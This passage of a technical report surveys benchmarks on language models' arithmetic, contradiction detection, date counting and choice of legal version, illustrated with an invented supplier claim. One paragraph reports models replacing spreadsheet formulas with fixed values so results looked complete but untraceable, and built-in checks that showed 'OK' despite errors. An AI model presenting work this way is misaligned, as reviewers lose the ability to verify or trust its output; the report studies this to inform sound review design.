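| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| NumericBench, lists of numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, main version | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |

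More reasoning made Gemini 3 much better with long numbers, using 21 times as many tokens, but slightly worse with short ones. GPT-5.4 came last on Number Cookbook's isolated tasks and first on the tests that put numbers in context. A good score on isolated sums is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle the same sums in a claim, and anyone choosing a model should test it on files like their own.

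Some scores look odd. Claude Opus 4.6 got 75.7% of the main GSM-Symbolic problems right but 85.5% of those with an extra clause, which should be harder. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning got barely a quarter of the school problems right, but 77% of the arithmetic in NumericBench. Part of this may come from how the evaluation prompted the models or read their answers.

The survey is also out of date on basic arithmetic, since the three leading models in Mohsenvand's test two months later made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits. But Ni did not rerun the test that used irrelevant figures, so the 65% drop was measured on models from 2024 and may be far too high for current ones.

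### What code execution fixes

With code execution, the model writes a short program and an ordinary computer runs it. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not drop markedly as the numbers got longer. It still made errors because it sometimes didn't run code and sometimes copied the result incorrectly. A review system can prevent both problems by running the program every time and writing its output straight into the record, so the model never retypes the number.

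The remaining errors come from what goes into the program. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on finding financial indicators, such as a company's ratio of liabilities to assets, using a search tool and the Python programming language. The best model got only about 40% of the final answers right. Yang and colleagues then recorded the first error in each of 300 failures.

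| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong data retrieved | 50.1% |
| Essential data missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong or partly wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Calculation | 2.7% |
| Answer to a different question | 1.0% |

Nearly nine in ten failures started with the data that the extraction step should supply. When Yang and colleagues provided the formula and the correct data, accuracy on company accounts and economic statistics was generally above 80% and often close to 100%. Accuracy stayed much lower for indicators based on share prices, which need more calculation steps. The few calculation errors included rounding too early.

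Formula errors are harder to spot than wrong inputs, because every number in the calculation can match its source. In one type, the model divided by the year-end balance when the indicator called for the average of the opening and closing balances. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) examined questions about credit card agreements, which resemble contract review more closely. Of 50 errors by one model, 35 came from applying the wrong formula or contract rule and only seven from arithmetic.

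In an earlier test, *QuantEval* (2026), models often identified the right formula but then made mistakes in arithmetic or units, and even GPT-5 scored below 60% on quantitative reasoning. The questions and models differ too much from those in later tests to show a trend, but the later results suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main problem.

The same is true of stronger models on harder work. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on building 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best system passed 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above. A task counted as failed if the system got any of its questions wrong. Misread instructions caused 44% of the failures, poor professional judgement 28%, and incorrectly built formulas only 11%. Among the Claude and GPT systems, misreading and poor judgement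 together caused 85% of failures.

Some of these mistakes would be serious in a payment review. One system paid a full monthly salary twice a month because the schedule was fortnightly. Another compared a gross profit that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. The spreadsheets often had built-in checks, but many of these only compared the system's figures with each other. In one workbook, the overall flag could show "OK" even when a check returned an error, because its formula counted only cells marked "FAIL".

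Reviewers can at least inspect a calculation in code if the model leaves the formula in place. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often replaced spreadsheet formulas with fixed values. The result looked complete, but nobody could trace or update the numbers. The models also combined unrelated quantities in a single formula, an error reviewers can't discover if only the value remains.

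### Calculating the excess in the invented claim

The inputs for the supplier's claim are the five amounts in the table headed "€ thousand". The ceiling is the contract value plus the amendment, assuming the amendment adds to the original price.

- Invoices: 480 + 510 + 422 = 1,412, or €1,412,000
- Ceiling: 1,200 + 150 = 1,350, or €1,350,000
- Excess: €1,412,000 − €1,350,000 = €62,000, about 4.6% of the ceiling

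The model's part is to write the program, which can be as short as this:

```
scale = 1000                     # heading: "€ thousand"
invoices = [480, 510, 422]       # table of amounts, invoice row
ceiling = [1200, 150]            # contract row, amendment row
excess = (sum(invoices) - sum(ceiling)) * scale
```

The code returns 62000. Its comments state where each input comes from, so a reviewer can check every line against the file without redoing the sum.

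The program would also run without reporting an error if it contained a mistake. If extraction had turned the third invoice into 442, the excess would be €82,000. If the model had left out the amendment, the excess would be €212,000. Rounding the invoice total to €1.4 million before subtracting would give an excess of €50,000, and rounding the other total from €1.35 million to €1.4 million as well would give zero. The program should therefore keep full amounts until the last step. Where cents matter, it should count in whole cents, because the binary fractions computers usually use can't represent most cent amounts exactly.

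Before the system uses the formula on real claims, someone who knows the contract should read it and test it on a few cases worked out by hand, including totals just below, exactly at and just above the ceiling. The reviewer also has to settle what can't be calculated, such as whether the invoices and the ceiling both include tax. If only the invoices do, the €62,000 may not be an excess.

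## Checking a document against itself

The calculation above was simple to set up because the reviewer knew which numbers to compare. A document can also contradict itself in places nobody asked about. A contract might give the tax rate as 6% on one page and 8% on another, or forbid early termination in one article and allow it in the next. Language models are fairly good at judging whether two statements conflict when given both, but much worse at finding the conflict in a long text.

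### Too many pairs to compare

A model searching a document for contradictions must choose which statements to compare, whereas a question such as "What is the tax rate?" specifies what to look for. A document with n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, very few of which conflict. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 statements and 499,500 for 1,000.

A language model reads the text and lists the conflicts it detects, without comparing these pairs one by one. Its answer doesn't show which comparisons it skipped.

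Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from the search. They gave open models two texts on the same subject, such as two news articles or two reviews of a scientific paper, and asked for every pair of conflicting statements. They then made the task easier in two steps. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B, the best of the 14 models:

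| What the model received | F1 on conflicts |
|---|---|
| Both full texts | 49% |
| Only the relevant statements, still to be paired | 75% |
| One pair at a time | 87% |

Searching for similar sentences solves only part of the problem. When a sentence conflicted with one in the other text, the most similar sentence there was the conflicting one 37% of the time, and the five most similar included it 80% of the time.

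The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, and Hossain and Karmaker tested them with reasoning switched off, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Other language models produced the answer key, and human checkers agreed with only 83.2% of the conflicts it listed. But the gap between judging conflicts and finding them is too large for errors in the key to explain, and it appeared in all five models tested on the easier steps.

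### The FinED-Bench test

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested the search on whole documents. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 financial documents from 2025, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The documents range from short stock reports to tender notices, insurance contracts and prospectuses. The errors belong to three classes:

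- General knowledge errors (42.9%) need no expertise to spot, such as the date 30 February or a missing number.
- Financial domain knowledge errors (30.3%) include a wrong technical term or a reference to the wrong law.
- Financial reasoning errors (26.8%) are contradictions between figures, dates or clauses, and wrong calculations.

The model had to quote each faulty sentence and assign it to one of 15 error types. An answer counted as correct only if the quotation matched or contained the faulty sentence and the error type was right. For example, GPT-4o flagged a waste plant's capacity given in "square meters per day" but called it a format error instead of a unit error, so it got no credit.

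GPT-4o, from 2024, had the highest overall F1 of the nine models, ahead of Qwen3-14B with 43.15%. The table compares it with human reviewers.

| Error class | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 | Human precision | Human recall | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39.16% | 78.83% | 52.33% | 83.33% | 60.61% | 70.18% |
| Domain knowledge | 43.23% | 52.36% | 47.36% | 85.00% | 44.74% | 58.62% |
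| Reasoning | 28.42% | 57.35% | 38.00% | 84.62% | 44.00% | 57.89% |
| All errors | 37.76% | 67.13% | 48.34% | – | – | 63.63% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors in every class than the two human reviewers, who read a sample of 100 documents. But fewer than half of its flags were correct, compared with more than four in five of the reviewers' flags. The reviewers were second-year finance students, so experienced auditors might do considerably better.

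Within the reasoning class, GPT-4o was far better at detecting errors in words and dates than in numbers. Its F1 score was between 43% and 52% on conflicting statements, clauses and times, but 16% on inconsistent figures and 9% on calculation errors. It found 60% of the inconsistent figures, but fewer than 10% of its flags for them were correct.

He et al. also report that F1 fell from 40.16% to 16.66% as document length rose from 2,500 to 50,200 words. Some drop is likely, since longer documents contain many more pairs to compare, but these figures don't isolate the effect of length because they come from different kinds of documents. The 16.66% is the best score on company bylaws, while the 40.16% matches Qwen3-14B's score on tender notices, where GPT-4o reached 44.61%. All the documents longer than 32,000 words also come from a separate set of only 24 documents with 83 errors. A better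 test would plant the same error in a short and a long version of one document.

In a trial with small Qwen models, cutting long documents into pieces raised average recall from 28.49% to 37.95% but lowered precision from 36.89% to 14.64%. A model that sees one piece at a time also can't find a contradiction between the first page and the last.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

GPT-4o ranked first on the test, which it had helped to create. It inserted the errors into short passages and then judged whether each one suited its context. Five finance experts checked the errors that remained. If GPT-4o discarded errors it couldn't recognise, the experts never saw them, and the test became easier for GPT-4o than for the other models.

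The benchmark's documents may also have mistakes of their own that the answer key left out. If a model correctly flagged one, it would count as a false positive, which would lower every model's measured precision. In a separate sample of 50 real financial documents, He and colleagues counted 187 errors, or nearly four per document.

The models are also old, since the GPT tests date from May 2025. GPT-5 later scored 53.38% on a set of 56 English documents. He and colleagues report no GPT-4o score for that set, but Qwen3-14B scored about the same on it as on the Chinese set, which suggests that GPT-5 is a moderate improvement over GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-14B's score on the main test from 27.19% to 43.15%, and GPT-4o doesn't reason this way. Current reasoning models would therefore probably beat GPT-4o's 48.34%, though nobody appears to have published their scores on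 the full test.

Planted errors would still differ from fraud if a newer model were tested. A planted error always contradicts something, but people who falsify accounts can keep their figures consistent. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with cases from the US securities regulator. A company that records next year's sales this year can publish accounts in which every total adds up. FinED-Bench therefore measures how well models catch careless mistakes and clumsy alterations, but shows little about how well they catch careful fraud.

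### Newer tests on accounts and audit files

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) compared language models with an ordinary program on the accounts of 43 large US companies. Each faulty set of accounts had one planted error. The program tested 15 relationships, for example that assets equal liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of 1,942 errors. It found every mismatch between figures that must be the same in two statements, such as net income, but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set, because some of the new rules needed items that the accounts didn't show.

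Many of the language models made the same mistake. They read 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with an error. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the clean sets, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. GPT-4.1 correctly added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The two figures differed because the simplified accounts left out Cisco's other current assets.

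The prompt caused some of the false alarms, because it listed simplified sums for the models to check. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, got the same prompt and caught every error without raising a false alarm. But some of the planted figures had stray decimals that made them easier to spot, and the model's recall fell to 79.0% once Panda rounded them.

The most recent results, from September 2026, are in *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), which uses six invented companies with an average of 179 files each. In each of its 45 tasks, a model had to fill in an audit worksheet by checking a company's records against supporting documents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all the scored checks in 69.17% of its attempts, but it did so in all eight attempts on only 44.44% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed them all in 43.61% of its attempts at medium reasoning effort and 71.11% at the maximum.

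In another 45 tasks, the models corrected worksheets that other models had filled in. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share that passed from 28.89% to 62.22%, the largest gain of the ten models, although review also made some individual worksheets worse. The worksheets specify which comparisons to make, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would find contradictions on their own. Even with this help, models sometimes looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that information was missing when it was in another file.

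Sorting contradictions by type is unreliable too. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) gave models passages of about 87 words, each known to contain a contradiction, and asked them which of 11 types it was. A small model trained for the task got 61.9% right. Marking the two conflicting claims improved the results, and correct marks helped more than marks from another model. Language models wrote all the passages, so real disclosures may differ. Still, if a system used a model to pick out the numerical contradictions and sent only those to code, it would probably miss some.

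### Dividing the work between code and model

A safer design uses code to test all the figures first. This requires an extraction record that lists every figure in the document, including those in running text. Each row must also describe what the figure measures, for which company and for which period.

A program can then run two kinds of tests. It compares all rows with the same description and flags different values, such as the two tax rates. It also recalculates each total from its parts. A computer can make half a million comparisons in well under a second, so the number of pairs is not a problem. The hard part is describing the rows so that the program compares the right ones. If one row is labelled "contract price" and another "total consideration", someone has to establish whether they mean the same thing.

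The program should allow for rounding and return a third result, "cannot test", for totals whose parts are not all in the document. That would have prevented the false alarm about Cisco. Reviewers can then decide whether to request the missing parts.

This leaves the language model to find contradictions in wording, where GPT-4o did better. Sorting the statements by subject reduces the number of pairs to compare. If 1,000 statements fall into 50 groups of 20, there are 9,500 pairs within the groups, about 2% of the original number. A statement may end up in the wrong group, so important clauses should go into several. *Privacy Washing* (2026) narrows the search in a similar way for privacy policies, by asking models whether a company's stated practice contradicts one of its commitments. One example pairs a promise not to sell personal data with a statement that the company shares data with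 advertising partners.

An automatic screen can pick out pairs of passages that may contradict each other, but those pairs need a second reading. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a simple classifier found 81.6% of the contradictions within legal documents, but only 37.3% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. A single reading by a language model isn't enough either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that no single combination of model and prompt caught every true contradiction in ten privacy policies, and that using different prompts caught more of them.

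Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, propose another way to search repeatedly. The model lists the conflicting sentences it finds, a program deletes them, and the model searches the remaining text, repeating the process until it finds nothing more. A final call filters the whole list. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, this method identified conflicting sentences better than a single search did, on documents of about 38 sentences. However, a deleted sentence may also conflict with a third one, so the final check should use the full document.

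For every contradiction, the model should return both quotations, their locations and a short explanation, so that a person can read the two passages side by side.

### The total in the cover letter

In the supplier's invented claim, the program compares the total in the cover letter with two sums, all in euros:

| First figure | Second figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the invoices: €1,412,000 | Total in the letter: €1,350,000 | Differ by €62,000 |
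| Contract value plus amendment: €1,350,000 | Total in the letter: €1,350,000 | Equal |

Rounding can't explain the difference in the first row. If the supplier rounded to the nearest €10,000, the exact figure behind €1.35 million would be between €1,345,000 and €1,355,000, but the invoices total €57,000 more than the top of that range.

The program can't tell which total the supplier meant, so the model or a reviewer has to read the sentence in the letter. In a request for final payment, a total most naturally means the amount invoiced, in which case the letter contradicts the invoices. If the supplier meant the contract's ceiling, the letter is right, but the invoices exceed it by €62,000. Either way, the reviewer should ask the supplier to explain the figure before deciding whether to believe the letter.

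The comparison works only because the supplier left the two figures inconsistent. If the table gave the third invoice as 360 instead of 422, the invoices would add up to €1,350,000 and both comparisons would pass. The reviewer would need a record from outside the file, such as the authority's own copy of the invoice, to detect the change.

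## Reading dates and computing deadlines

The supplier must also have filed the claim on time. The authority accepted the goods on 31 August 2024, and the supplier filed on 3 March 2025. Claims are due within six months of acceptance, assuming this rule governs the contract. Since there is no 31 February, the deadline depends on how the reviewer counts six months.

| Way of counting | Last day to file | Claim of 3 March 2025 |
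|---|---|---|
| Six calendar months, ending on the last day of February | 28 February | Three days late |
| 180 days | 27 February | Four days late |
| Six months of 31 days, or 186 days | 5 March | Accepted |
| Six calendar months, with "31 February" running over into March | 3 March | Accepted |

The first row shows how a period in months is usually counted. German law, for example, rounds down to the last day of a shorter month, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for turning legal rules into verified code. The 180-day count correctly rejects this claim, but it would also reject a claim filed on time on 28 February. The last two rows wrongly accept the claim. JavaScript, a common programming language, uses the last row's method by default, so using code does not guarantee the right deadline.

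### Recognising, converting and counting

To check a deadline, a model has to recognise a date in the text, convert it to a standard form such as 2024-08-31, and count from it. A model can do the first two well and still count badly.

In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) asked ten mostly small models whether two dates in different formats, such as 20251403 and March 14th 2025, were the same day. Every model got at least 88% right. On questions that required adding to or subtracting from a date, the best model got 65% right and GPT-4o-mini got 57%. Part of the gap is because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess.

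### Dates in fragments

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that tokens were part of the problem. As with other numbers, software can split a date in awkward places. It may cut 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, so that the middle token contains the end of the year and the whole month. Their date fragmentation ratio compares a model's tokens with an ideal split into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 s + 0.10 d + 0.05 (N − N₀) + 0.30 θ

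Here s is 1 if the tokens break up the year, month or day, and d is 1 if separators such as slashes are lost. N − N₀ is the number of extra tokens, and θ runs from 0 for identical tokens to 1 when none match. For 10271606, or 27 October 1606, the ideal split is 10 · 27 · 1606. Llama 3 splits it into 102 · 716 · 06, which breaks up the parts (s = 1) and matches no ideal token (θ = 1) but adds no extra tokens, so F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

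Across six model families and four historical periods, accuracy tended to be lower when tokenizers fragmented dates more (correlation −0.61). Rare dates, such as those before 2000 or after 2025, tended to be more fragmented, but they also appear less often in training text, so fragmentation may explain only part of the errors. Separators seemed to help. GPT-4o-mini got 71.2% right with dates like 14/03/2025 and 61.2% with the same dates written without slashes.

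Models can partly repair the damage. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Bhatia and colleagues tested at which layer its internal activity first shows whether two dates match. For dates up to 2010, this was layer 4 in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and layer 12 in one with 0.5 billion. For more recent dates, it was layer 17 in the larger model, and no layer in the smaller model showed whether the dates matched.

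### Years along a line

In a March 2026 follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends more on the tokens or on how the model represents time internally. They built MultiTempBench from 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each one in four date formats, which made 15,000 questions. Some use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar instead of the Gregorian one.

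A model represents each year as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. If the points for 1990 to 2024 lie in order along a straight line, a weighted sum of the numbers recovers the year, and adding ten years means moving a fixed distance along that line. Bhatia and colleagues fitted such a sum and used its R² to measure how linear the representation is.

GPT-4o had the highest average of the 20 models, at 62.7%. Its scores ranged from 51.7% in Hausa to 71.3% in Arabic.

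Fragmentation predicted failure in date arithmetic better than the linear representation did in Hausa and Arabic, which the study treats as low-resource languages because less training text is available in them. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.17 in English. The linear representation was the better predictor in English, German and Chinese. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 in English and 0.10 in Hausa. A regression on 285,000 answers that allowed for differences between questions and between models showed the same pattern.

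Two languages are too few to establish a rule for all low-resource ones, and Arabic is an odd example because GPT-4o did best in it. The study also did not test whether changing the tokens or the representations would change accuracy. Tokens are probably a minor concern for files in English, German or Chinese. For rarer languages and calendars, it seems sensible to have a program convert dates before the model reasons about them.

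The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning or tools, so the scores understate what current systems can do. The open model gpt-oss-20b, which is built to reason before answering, scored only 20.0%.

### Calendars other than the Western one

In Japan, official documents often count years within an era, which changes when a new emperor takes the throne. Heisei 31 ended on 30 April 2019, and Reiwa 1 began the next day. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 converted Western years to Japanese ones almost perfectly but struggled to add ten years across a change of era. The date ten years after 19 September Heisei 27 is 19 September Reiwa 7, but a typical error was to give a year such as Heisei 37, which never existed. A system can avoid this error by converting Heisei 27 to 2015, adding ten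 years and converting 2025 back to Reiwa 7.

GPT-4o converted dates between calendars much more accurately when it wrote code. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) tested models on six calendars with questions such as what the Hebrew date will be a certain number of days after a given Western date. Six models averaged 34.5% accuracy, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 59.29%. GPT-4o scored 43.69% with web search and 95.31% when it wrote a short program that called a calendar conversion tool. The same tool produced the answer key, so the higher score measures how well GPT-4o used the tool and can't reveal errors in the tool.

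### Current models and legal time limits

Newer models count days well. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested models on Chinese civil cases in August 2026. These are the scores with reasoning switched on:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Days between two events (accuracy) | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Whether a legal right has lapsed (accuracy) | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| Whether the time limit for suing has expired (F1) | 70.0% | 73.8% |

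The day-counting questions were multiple choice, which makes them easier. The two time-limit tests had only 180 and 109 cases and required knowledge of the law as well as skill with dates. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's scores on both tests but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's, which were 77.2% and 83.0% without it.

Small models still make many date and time errors when they work without code. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven small models in November 2026 on time zones, clock changes and working days. The best, GPT-5-nano, got 73.2% of 500 realistic questions right. Larger models would probably do better, since they consistently beat smaller ones on the date problems in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026).

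A correct format is poor evidence that a date is correct. On the generated questions, explicit formatting instructions raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

### Choosing the event to count from

*Closing the Loop* attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines and calls the deadline calculation "purely algorithmic". The counting is algorithmic, but someone must first decide which event starts the period. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) show how much the result depends on that decision. They compared models that answer directly with a system in which a model extracts the dated events and a program computes the deadline.

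The test cases were UK employment claims, which are due three calendar months less one day after the dismissal. Mandatory conciliation pauses this time limit. Six judgments from 2025 and 2026 provided seven rulings on whether a claim was on time. GPT-5.4 subtracted the day in all seven answers, but it gave the correct date for only three of the six deadlines that could be computed.

In two of the seven answers, the model's working showed that the claim was late, but its verdict was that the claim was on time. Across three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes, this happened in six of 21 answers, and the reverse error never occurred. The answer format put the verdict before the calculation, which may have caused the contradiction. Having code derive the verdict from the computed date would prevent it.

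Given human-checked facts, the program reproduced six of the seven rulings and matched both deadlines the judges had stated. The seventh judgment left out dates the program needed.

Zhyrko and colleagues then shifted the dismissal dates to create 427 variants close to the deadline. A small model, Gemma 4, extracted the facts for the program and also answered the same cases directly. On the variants that both methods answered, the program was right 90.2% of the time and the direct answers 61.2%. But the program gave no answer for a third of the variants. If these count as errors, it scored 60.4% against 64.6% for direct answers. The variants all come from the same seven rulings. The same program also generated the answer key, so the test could not detect an error in the program's legal rule.

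Most problems came from identifying the starting event. When the extracted event had the right date, the program was right 98.3% of the time. When it declined to answer, it had usually found no suitable event or several conflicting ones. In a separate test on contracts, a model counted 21 days from the date of a letter, although under the clause the period ran from the agreement's entry into force. A legal professional who reviewed the tool's output on immigration documents found a deadline counted from the decision, although by law it runs from notification. For the supplier's claim, the corresponding mistake would be to count from delivery of the goods instead of their acceptance.

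### A procedure for dates

As with amounts, the extraction record should keep each date exactly as the document shows it and store the converted year-month-day form in a separate field.

Before calculating, a person who knows the rule should write down how to count:

- The event that starts the period, and whether that day counts.
- The unit, such as calendar months, days or working days.
- What happens if the last month is too short.
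- What happens if the last day is not a working day.

A period given in months should stay in months until the program adds it to a date. In one contract, a model recorded the same period as three months, 90 days and 30 days in three different fields. The order of the steps can also change the result. If the supplier's rule had the British "less one day", the result would be 27 February if the program added the six months first and 28 February if it subtracted the day first.

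Under the German rules, a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. The supplier's deadline, 28 February 2025, was a Friday, so it doesn't move because of the weekend. But 28 February is a public holiday in the Spanish region of Andalusia, where a similar rule would move the deadline to Monday 3 March, and the claim would be on time. The program therefore needs the right local calendar.

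If no such extension applies, the calculation in Python is short:

```
from datetime import date
from dateutil.relativedelta import relativedelta

accepted = date(2024, 8, 31)    # acceptance record
filed = date(2025, 3, 3)        # claim for final payment
deadline = accepted + relativedelta(months=6)
days_late = (filed - deadline).days
```

The deadline is 28 February 2025, so the claim is three days late. Test cases for this code should include month ends and leap years. For example, six months from 31 August 2023 should be 29 February 2024.

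A person needs to check the amendment's date, 05/06/2024, which means 5 June if the day comes first and 6 May if the month does. No other date in the file uses slashes, so there is no pattern to follow. The same ambiguity affects 132 days of every year, when the day is 12 or less and differs from the month number.

*Date Fragments* accepted either reading of an ambiguous date as correct, so a high score on its test doesn't show that a model would notice the ambiguity. For the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, which can mean 5 April or 4 May, it allowed two answers 29 days apart. A review system should store both readings and ask someone to check the signed amendment or the authority's contract register.

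In this file, both readings of the date fall before the goods were accepted, so the filing deadline stays the same. The date could still matter if the supplier issued an invoice between 6 May and 5 June, when the lower ceiling may still have applied. The file does not include the invoice dates, so the reviewer would have to request them.

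## Finding the rule that applied on the relevant date

The supplier's claim is three days late under the six-month rule. Since 1 January 2025, a newer rule has allowed nine months for contracts signed on or after that date. It would move the deadline from 28 February to 31 May 2025, but the parties signed this contract in March 2023, so the six-month limit still applies. A reviewer or model that looks up only the current rule will wrongly accept the claim.

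The date of an event, such as the signing of a contract, usually determines which version of a rule applies. The document that reports the event may be much newer, and the authority's decision newer still. The as-of date is whichever of these dates determines the version. It is never the language model's training cutoff, but the cutoff can still determine which version the model uses, because the model has no information about later changes unless the system supplies it.

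### Two opposite errors

A model can choose a version of a rule that is too old or too new. Staleness means answering from knowledge that was correct during training but is now out of date. Recency bias means preferring the newer version when an older one governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example of each from German law.

- In February 2025 a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email. Until the end of 2024 the tenant needed a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email is enough. A model with a stale rule will call the objection invalid.
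- In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood test for a driver who seems drunk, without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017 the police may order such tests themselves, so a model with recency bias will call the order lawful.

Newer training data or a search for current law can correct staleness but may worsen recency bias. Each error can also make the other harder to detect. A model that never learned of the nine-month rule would get the supplier's deadline right but would wrongly apply the six-month period to a contract signed in February 2025.

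Models also reproduce some past versions of a law more accurately than others. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of Chinese law as they stood at different times between 2000 and 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to their training cutoffs, and worse on older and newer ones.

### The Chinese Civil Code test

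In 2021 China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, but courts still apply them to many disputes about earlier events. For example, a court that rules in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the law in force in 2016.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, turned 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 into a test called TALD-Bench. In half of them the court applied old law, and in the other half the Civil Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of provisions the court cited. The score for a case is

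provisions the model named in the right version / provisions named by the court, the model or both

Suppose the court cited two articles of the old Contract Law. The model names the first correctly, replaces the second with its successor in the Civil Code, and adds an unrelated article. One of its three answers is right, so it scores 33%. Because the score falls both when the model picks the wrong article and when it picks the wrong version of the law, the comparison between old-law and new-law cases matters more than either score alone.

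All nine models in the main test scored above 70% where new law applied and below 25% where old law did. These scores come from runs at high reasoning effort, or in reasoning mode, if the model had one. The table shows three of these models, followed by two newer ones that Huang and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Old law governs | New law governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | High | 23.7% | 70.1% |
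| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 13.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 41.0% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 32.3% | 71.7% |

The errors suggest recency bias. Applying the Civil Code in place of an older statute accounted for 69% to 94% of each main model's errors, while the opposite mistake accounted for at most 14%.

The newer models do better on old law, but partly at the expense of new law. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.4% on old-law cases and 78.8% on new-law cases. With medium reasoning effort, its old-law score rose by about 29 points and its new-law score fell by about 11. The test doesn't include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may have improved further.

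Lack of knowledge explains little of this. When Huang and colleagues showed the nine models the text of a provision and asked only which of two statutes it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition. Guessing would get half of these questions right, and 16 is a small number, but a model with as little knowledge as its old-law score suggests could hardly have done so well.

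### What hints and extra reasoning changed

In their standard prompt, Huang and colleagues asked which provisions should apply and didn't mention dates. They then added a short hint to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, meaning the application of a law to events before it took effect. The hint didn't tell the model which version of the law to choose. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 13.5% to 47.4% and GPT-5.4's from 23.7% to 41.6%, both at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from 1.4% to 11.3%.

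A longer hint explained that new law normally doesn't apply to earlier events and listed the exceptions. It helped some models further. Qwen3-80B in its reasoning mode rose from 2.8% without a hint to 38.6% with the short one and 51.2% with the long one.

Extra reasoning alone was much less reliable. It raised GPT-5.4 from 2.1% to 23.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 never scored above 2.6% at any level of effort, and Qwen3-30B fell from 29.2% without reasoning to 2.0% with it. Once the models had a hint, reasoning usually helped a lot. With the long hint, Qwen3-80B scored 51.2% with reasoning and 6.6% without it. The most likely explanation is that these models start from the newer law and rarely check that choice unless the prompt directs them to the dates.

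Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases, so a hint that made models favour old law everywhere would have produced the same gains. Adding such a hint to a prompt is easy, but anyone who adds one should also test it on cases where the new rule governs.

### What a court's citation proves

Using court citations as the answer key has advantages. The labels come from judges deciding actual disputes, no language model helped choose them, and they exist in large numbers. They show which law the court applied.

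The test results don't show that the courts were right. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments for extraction mistakes. A Chinese court may also cite a specific article of the Civil Code to support its reasoning while older law still governs the dispute, so a citation doesn't always identify the governing law. The test was also designed with an even split between old and new law. In an office where nearly all cases fall under current rules, the same model would make far fewer version errors.

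The labels also can't show whether the wrong version would have changed the result. The Civil Code kept much of the older statutes' content, so some of the errors may have been harmless.

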